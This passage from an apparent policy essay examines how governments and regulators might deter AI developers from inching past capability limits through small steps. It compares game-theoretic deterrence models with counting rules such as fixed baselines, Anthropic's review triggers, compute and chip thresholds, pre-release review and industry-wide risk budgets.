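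Making the chance real is difficult. A government that only says it might respond can still choose not to, and when the time comes it will prefer not to hurt itself. If it does nothing, it confirms what the challenger suspected. Schelling therefore thought that the final decision must be partly outside the threatener's control. During the Cold War, a limited war in Europe could have grown into a nuclear one through panic, a false alarm or a misunderstanding, whatever either government wanted. To create such a risk, a government had to do something that left both sides less sure of keeping control. It couldn't do so by announcing that it was now 7 percent ready for all-out war instead of 2 percent.

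This kind of threat also stays credible after a small violation goes unpunished, which is its main advantage over a promise to punish every step. One unpunished step shows that such a promise was false, but it is only weak evidence against a threat that each step carries a small risk. Schelling compares the challenger to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette, who has no reason to think the game is safe.

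Slicing a prize into small steps doesn't help the challenger much unless the risk of a response falls faster than the size of the step, for example because nobody notices very small ones. If every step carries a 3 percent risk, a challenger who takes ten steps has a 26 percent chance of provoking a response along the way, and one who takes 100 has a 95 percent chance. In that case the challenger would do better to take fewer, larger steps, which are easier to see.

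With one challenger, both sides run the same accumulating risk and both have a reason to stop. With many challengers, the deterrer runs more risk than any one of them. If ten developers each take one step anyway, each has run a 3 percent risk, while the deterrer has run a 26 percent risk of having to act at least once. After fifty steps, the deterrer's risk is 78 percent. The deterrer can accept that risk if its response is a lawsuit. But if its response is an attack on a datacenter that might start a war, it has made itself far more likely to fight over a series of trivial steps than any developer was to be punished for one.

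Developers in this example shouldn't take any step, because a 3 percent chance of losing 50 outweighs a gain of 1, but people often don't reason that way. Tyler concludes that deterrence reduces crime but that its effects are typically weak. In one study of drug laws he cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 percent of the variance. Most of this research concerns individuals, and a company with a legal department may calculate more carefully. Still, although a 3 percent chance of losing 50 averages out to a loss of 1.5, Tyler's ranking suggests that a certain loss of 1.5 would usually deter better.

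Schelling notes that a gamble of this kind scales down a threat that comes in only one size. A regulator can set a smaller fine, so it has little need to gamble. A state whose only effective option is a destructive attack has more need to, though it is hard to see how a government could safely arrange a 3 percent chance of launching one.

Firms already face some uncertainty about punishment, because state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers can cause trouble for a developer, and a federal regulator that had come to terms with the company couldn't stop them. A regulator could add to this uncertainty by inspecting firms at random, as tax authorities do with audits, and punishing any violations it finds. That would be much easier to defend in court than choosing at random which of ten guilty firms to sue.

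### Waiting for a large step

Economists have also made a case for deliberately leaving the small step unpunished. Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, model a small probing attack that may precede a larger one. The deterrer announces in advance whether it will punish the first attack, the second, both or neither. A strong deterrer loses less by punishing than a weak one does. Either type can later go back on its announcement, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

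The challengers also come in two types. A calculating challenger attacks only if it expects to gain. A committed challenger makes the small attack regardless of the threat, then tries to stop and may or may not succeed. Levine and Ohanian compare the committed challenger that stops to a German leader who really wanted only the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia.

In an invented example of the model, 80 of 100 challengers are calculating and 20 are committed, and half of the committed ones manage to stop after the small attack. The deterrer loses 1 from a small attack, 3 from a large one, and 1.5 each time it punishes. The penalty is just heavy enough to keep the calculating challengers from starting.

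| What the deterrer threatens to punish | Small attacks | Large attacks | Deterrer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 | 370 |
| The small attack only | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| The large attack only | 20 | 10 | 65 |

Both threats keep out the same 80 calculating challengers, who anticipate the penalty whenever it is due. The deterrer does better by waiting because it never needlessly punishes the ten committed challengers who stop by themselves. Levine and Ohanian prove that if there is only one type of deterrer, it should never punish the first attack.

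When the deterrer may be strong or weak, the model has three outcomes, and which is best for the deterrer depends on the costs:

- Both types let the small attack pass and the calculating challengers stay out, because they expect punishment for a large one. This works when backing out would be expensive, so that challengers believe the threat.
- The strong type punishes the small attack to prove its strength, while the weak type backs out and later suffers the large attack. Calculating challengers always make the small attack, since it shows them which type they face.
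- The deterrer never punishes anything, and the challenger always attacks. This is best when the large attack wouldn't do enough damage to justify the cost of deterring it.

The usual belief that letting a step pass shows weakness is true only in the middle case. In the first case, a deterrer can safely let a small step go because everyone already expects it to resist a large one. A written law may support that expectation, since a government would have to repeal or openly ignore it to back out. Anthropic's board could vote to drop the company's promise to pause, and a promise that easy to revoke is a poor reason for anyone to ignore early steps.

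Levine and Ohanian apply the model to several conflicts. They count NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 as a strong deterrer punishing a probe over Kosovo, and no larger attack followed. In their reading, Britain let Hitler's small step go in 1938 but remained committed to punishing a larger one, which it did when he invaded Poland. Their example of harmless restraint is Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, which met a negligible response and led to no attack on Greece or the rest of the island in the following 49 years.

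These cases are weak evidence. When the threat fails, as it did with Hitler, Levine and Ohanian conclude that the challenger was of the committed type, so almost any history would fit their account. The Cyprus case also depends on treating the invasion as one step. Turkey landed in July 1974 and then, after a ceasefire, launched a second, larger offensive in August, taking most of the territory it still holds. Counted separately, the two look like a small step that met little resistance and a large one that followed within weeks.

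Waiting makes sense in Levine and Ohanian's model but not in the ten-slice example, where resisting was worthwhile only for the first two slices. The difference is in the size of the steps. In the model, most of the harm comes in the second attack, so the deterrer still has plenty to protect after letting the first one go. In the example, every slice is the same size, so the deterrer has less to protect after each one and no large step to wait for.

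The main danger with many developers is that together they can go a long way past a limit without any of them taking a large step. The deterrer also learns less by waiting when there are many developers, because in Levine and Ohanian's model it learns by watching what the same challenger does next. They contrast their model with an earlier one by Daniel Treisman, in which a deterrer faces different challengers in turn, as Britain faced the United States and then France in the late 19th century. They say punishing the first challenger may make sense there because it may discourage the second.

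Waiting for a large step has one advantage when there are many developers. A single credible threat against large steps applies to all of them at once, and the deterrer never has to choose which small step to punish as an example. Some AI steps, such as GPT-6 Astra's jump in hacking ability, have been large enough for such a threat to be useful.

### Which policy suits which limit

The choice among these policies depends mostly on what the deterrer would lose by responding, the spillover, the size of the steps and whether anyone can reverse them.

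| Policy | Cost of responding | Spillover | Step size | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish every step | Low, or high if spillover makes up for it | Needed unless punishing is very cheap | Small steps that officials can measure | Most useful if later steps are hard to undo |
| Stay vague about the penalty | Moderate, with mild responses available | Needed, since firms must take one case as a warning | Steps of uncertain seriousness | Early steps should be reversible, because the line becomes clear only by trial |
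| Leave it to chance | High and hard to scale down | Not needed if each developer believes in its own risk | Any size, if the risk doesn't vanish for small steps | Little help if a step has already done its damage |
| Wait for a large step | High enough that needless punishment matters | Not needed, since one threat covers everyone | Small steps first, with most of the harm in a later large one | Early steps must be reversible or fairly harmless |

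A regulator dealing with firms in its own country is in the best position to hold a threshold. It can punish every late or missing report, inspect at random, and save its heaviest penalties for large jumps in capability, all without having to decide whether a 2 percent improvement deserves a lawsuit.

Rival states have fewer good options. A promise to punish every slightly larger training run would sound like a bluff, and waiting for an unmistakable jump might mean acting too late. They would probably have to respond early and mildly, in ways the other side can recognize, and leave some uncertainty about what comes next. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months.

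With open-weight models, the large step that a deterrer waits for may be the release it most needed to stop. It would do better to prevent that release or make the model harder to misuse.

All four policies work worst when many developers each take a small step, responding is burdensome, and punishing one developer doesn't restrain the others. A deterrer in that position would need to make responding much less burdensome, or find a rule that triggers a response when the steps together go too far.

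## Which rules can count small steps together?

Small steps can trigger a response if somebody adds them up from a starting point that doesn't move with each step. Developers, regulators and researchers have used or proposed several such rules, which differ mainly in who counts and what they count.

| Rule | What people count | Who counts | What triggers a response | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
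| Fixed baseline | Danger added since one date | Usually the developer | The added danger passes a set amount | The date recedes, and testers can't recreate it |
| Cumulative review | Change since the last full assessment | The developer | A set total gain or a set period | Measures of change are rough |
| Legal computing threshold | Operations used to train a model | The developer, which informs a regulator | A total such as 10²⁶ | Each year developers need less computing for the same ability |
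| Physical line | Chips, chip factories, datacenters | Governments | More than the permitted amount | It delays useful AI as well |
| Review before release | The danger of a model not yet published | A regulator or committee | A plan to publish the weights | It stops at the border |
| Monitoring of total risk | Danger from all developers together | A public body, if one existed | The total passes a limit | Somebody must still choose whom to stop |

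### Comparing every model with one date

Under a fixed baseline, testers compare each new model with the world as it was on one date. In the earlier example, where fifteen firms in turn each added 5 percent to the risk of the riskiest model available, a fixed limit stopped the ninth firm.

Few developers measure risk this way. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most safety frameworks consider what a new model "uniquely" makes possible beyond existing models.

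Anthropic keeps some of its reference points fixed, including the 2023 models behind its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also promised a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that clearly surpassed Opus 4.5. The company still believed its models couldn't do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but this was getting harder to establish and depended more on subjective judgment than the company liked.

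A specific model stays useful as a reference point for longer than a year does. Anthropic can keep Opus 4.5 and run it on tests invented later, but nobody can recreate the conditions of 2023. Testers usually estimate what a model adds by comparing people who have it with people who have only older tools. Within a few years, they may struggle to find chemists who trained without AI. If chemists who trained with AI lack skills that their predecessors had, the comparison group will do worse, and a new model will seem to help an attacker more than it does. If the internet has filled up with good instructions written by AI, the comparison group will do better, and the model will look safer.

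A fixed baseline date also gets harder to defend, because eventually every new model exceeds the limit and developers ask for a later date. Suppose a regulator lets risk rise 50 percent above a starting level of 100, and moves the baseline to a later date whenever the best models reach the limit. The limit goes from 150 to 225 and then to about 338, so the regulator has a moving baseline with longer steps.

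Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets its threshold for automated AI research at AI that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or at progress twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect. That progress must also be double the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. If models normally improve as much in a year as a ninefold increase in training would allow, the company would look for something like an 81-fold increase. A gradual speedup can't raise this baseline, because the baseline excludes periods when AI was already doing much of the work.

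The July revision clarified that Anthropic wouldn't treat the threshold as crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but total progress stayed constant or slowed. In that case, the trend might just continue. AI could therefore take over a large share of the research without meeting the test for speed, as long as other sources of progress were declining.

### Reviews that small updates can trigger

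Anthropic used to have a rule that was well suited to catching gradual change. Under its May 2025 policy, it compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, which might be several releases back. It had to fully assess the new model if effective compute had grown at least fourfold since then, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

Effective compute measures an improvement by the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a model does as well on a set of tests as its predecessor would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times as large, even if the gain came from better methods.

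Suppose each update raises effective compute by a quarter, and a fourfold gain triggers a full assessment. No update reaches that threshold when compared with the one before it, but the seventh does when compared with the last assessed model, because the total gain is 3.8 times after six updates and 4.8 times after seven. If the gains are too small or too hard to measure, a full assessment still takes place on a fixed schedule.

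The assessors then had to show that the model was well short of certain dangerous abilities. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. The starting point for counting moved after each assessment, but the dangerous abilities they checked for stayed the same.

Reviews like these are safe only if a model can't cross the threshold between one review and the next. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would be triggered while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. A model that barely passed could then grow fourfold before its next review and still be a factor of 1.5 below. In October 2024 the company dropped the figure because it couldn't predict such margins with confidence, and admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to provide the buffer. Without a buffer,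 a model that passes by only a factor of two could cross the threshold halfway to its next review. The 2025 policy partly addressed this by letting the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, limit further training of a model that was barely under the threshold.

The rule also depended on Anthropic's own counting. The company said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question, and it planned to track effective compute only during the first phase of training. For later improvements, it used elapsed time because it had no good way to measure them.

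Testing deadlines have also loosened. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Three days hardly matter, and the company had a decent reason for the change, since frequent deadlines had made teams rush. But six months is a long time in this field. For example, METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

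The LessWrong post *anthropic rewrote its rsp* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. A reply, apparently from someone at the company, said the policy already required one at least every six months.

The 2026 policy does not include the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every few months. Between reports, it must analyze any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also analyze a model used only by its own staff within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

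Small gains can still add up under this wording because the comparison isn't simply with the last release. But "significantly" has no numerical definition. An analysis in the documentation for an ordinary release also counts, so a series of small releases, each with its own short analysis, might never require a special one.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more than the way small steps are counted. A model that failed its assessment used to get stronger safeguards, whereas the new triggers mainly lead to published reports. GovAI notes that these reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic will pay an outside reviewer to check roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

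### Adding up computing power

Lawmakers have mostly counted computing power, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes as the common first measure for finding models that need more oversight. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning. A developer that starts with a model trained on 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 5 × 10²⁴ with each update will therefore exceed the threshold with the fifth update, however minor that update is.

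The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, though the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Firms that modify other people's models are a harder case. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a firm as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did. If ten firms in turn each used 30 percent of the original amount to improve the same model, together they would use three times as much computing as the original developer, yet none of them would pass a third. A firm can also strip out a model's safeguards with far less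 than a third.

A threshold set in computing operations also becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is well below California's threshold and only about twice Europe's. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover many more firms, including some with little money for compliance.

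Crossing either line only adds duties, since neither law forbids a developer to train a larger model.

### Drawing the line at chips

Governments can count chips and datacenters before anyone starts training. In an essay, MIRI proposes moving the red line back to advanced chip fabrication, or to concentrating the computing power for frontier AI in datacenters, to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all. MIRI doubts that intervening near the end can work. In the tabletop exercises the essay's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but not even physical strikes halted AI development.

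Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A developer with 13,000 of them could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days. If governments allowed no more than 5,000 chips in one place, the same run would take about 230 days. If better methods then cut the computing needed to a third, it would take about 77 days. Governments would therefore have to keep tightening a physical limit too, as methods improve.

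A developer might also get around a limit on each datacenter by spreading a training run over several sites. A limit on the total number of advanced chips in a country would prevent this, and would also count the purchases of many firms that each buy a few. Officials would argue about how many chips there are, which is easier to settle than how dangerous a model is.

MIRI concedes that its proposal would delay some benefits of advanced AI. The delay could be considerable, because the chips that train new models also run existing ones, and a limit low enough to stop a dangerous training run might also restrict how many people could use existing AI. MIRI accepts the delay because it fears superintelligence. A government that considers the danger remote would not, and two governments that disagree about the danger will probably disagree about how many chips to allow. MIRI says that researchers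 need to explain why states haven't already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

### Acting before a release

Maass mainly advises defenders facing salami tactics to act in advance, so that the challenger has to decide whether to escalate. In 2016 NATO decided to send battalions to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. *Salami Tactics* recommends using such troops to strengthen local defenses, not only to signal that allies would respond later. Slowing an invader also gives the defender more time to act before the change becomes permanent.

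For open-weight models, the corresponding measure is to control when the weights are released. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. This is a good argument for staged access. The developer first offers the model only on its own servers, then lets vetted researchers examine the weights, and publishes them only if nothing alarming turns up. The developer can stop at any stage before the last, and defenders get time to fix the software flaws the model can find.

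A review before release also avoids the problem of spillover. All developers have to pass the same review, so a regulator doesn't need to punish one to deter the others.

But if the reviewers ask only what the model adds to the models people can already download, they will approve one small step after another. Tse and colleagues want the thresholds for concern to be more conservative for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

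A strict absolute standard could amount to a ban. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, its safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. According to a footnote, this might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights, because users can probably remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

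Tse and colleagues describe what the public would lose. Some research into how models work requires the weights, some organizations can't send sensitive data to an outside company, and speakers of less common languages may need to adapt a model themselves because its developer won't. The researchers would therefore apply their framework only to open models whose dangerous abilities are at or near the frontier.

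Maass admits that governments may not want to pay for measures in advance. Salami tactics usually target things that the state trying to deter them cares little about, and a government might hesitate to fund thorough reviews of models that each seem only slightly better than the last. It also can't review a release in another country. China's proposed registration of AI exports could serve as a checkpoint for Chinese models, but Beijing would decide which models passed.

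### Adding up the risk from everyone

None of these rules measures the combined danger from all developers. Williams and colleagues think a gradual buildup of risk is plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for managing the risk from a single AI system, defines risk as the expected harm from the system's behavior over a set period, with each outcome weighted by its probability. It gives each component of the system a share of a "risk budget". A regulator could in principle do the same for an industry, giving each developer a share. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000 deaths in a year would use up 10 expected deaths of the budget.

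The shares couldn't simply be added together, though. If three models could each help the same 100 attackers, the total is 100 attackers, not 300, and stopping one developer would still leave all 100 with help. Developers' own figures wouldn't help much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they test, and how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold. Their baselines differ too. A monitoring body could begin by running the same tests on every company's models and on one old model for reference. This would show how far the whole industry had moved, though it wouldn't produce a figure for expected deaths.

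Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence so that developers don't drift toward the weakest ones. It also suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and letting one analysis cover many similar models.

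If such a body finds that the total is too high, it still has to choose whom to stop. The simplest choice is the next developer in line, like the ninth firm in the earlier example. The body wouldn't have to judge who was most dangerous, but it would be rewarding the eight that went first. Developers who saw the total nearing the limit would also have a reason to release quickly.

The body could instead stop the developer whose model adds the most risk. With three interchangeable models, there might be no such developer, so the body would have to act against all three or accept them all. In Williams and colleagues' hypothetical asbestos example, courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine owner liable.

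If the body sold permits, as some governments do for pollution, it would not have to choose which companies get them, but the richest would probably buy most of them. Permits would also work much better for chips, which officials can count, than for risk.

The body could also announce in advance that every developer must add certain safeguards once the total reaches a limit. No developer could then complain of unfair treatment, but each would still have a reason to take one more step, as it would under a threat to ban the whole industry. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, eight of ten groups cooperated successfully when they knew exactly where the threshold was, which gives some reason for hope. But those players faced a large and certain loss if they fell short, and a requirement to add safeguards might not worry developers nearly as much.

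Open-weight models make all these choices harder. Nobody can recall published weights, so the body could lower the total risk only by strengthening defenses or by restricting developers that still control their models. Those developers would bear most of the burden, which would give them a reason to publish their weights early.
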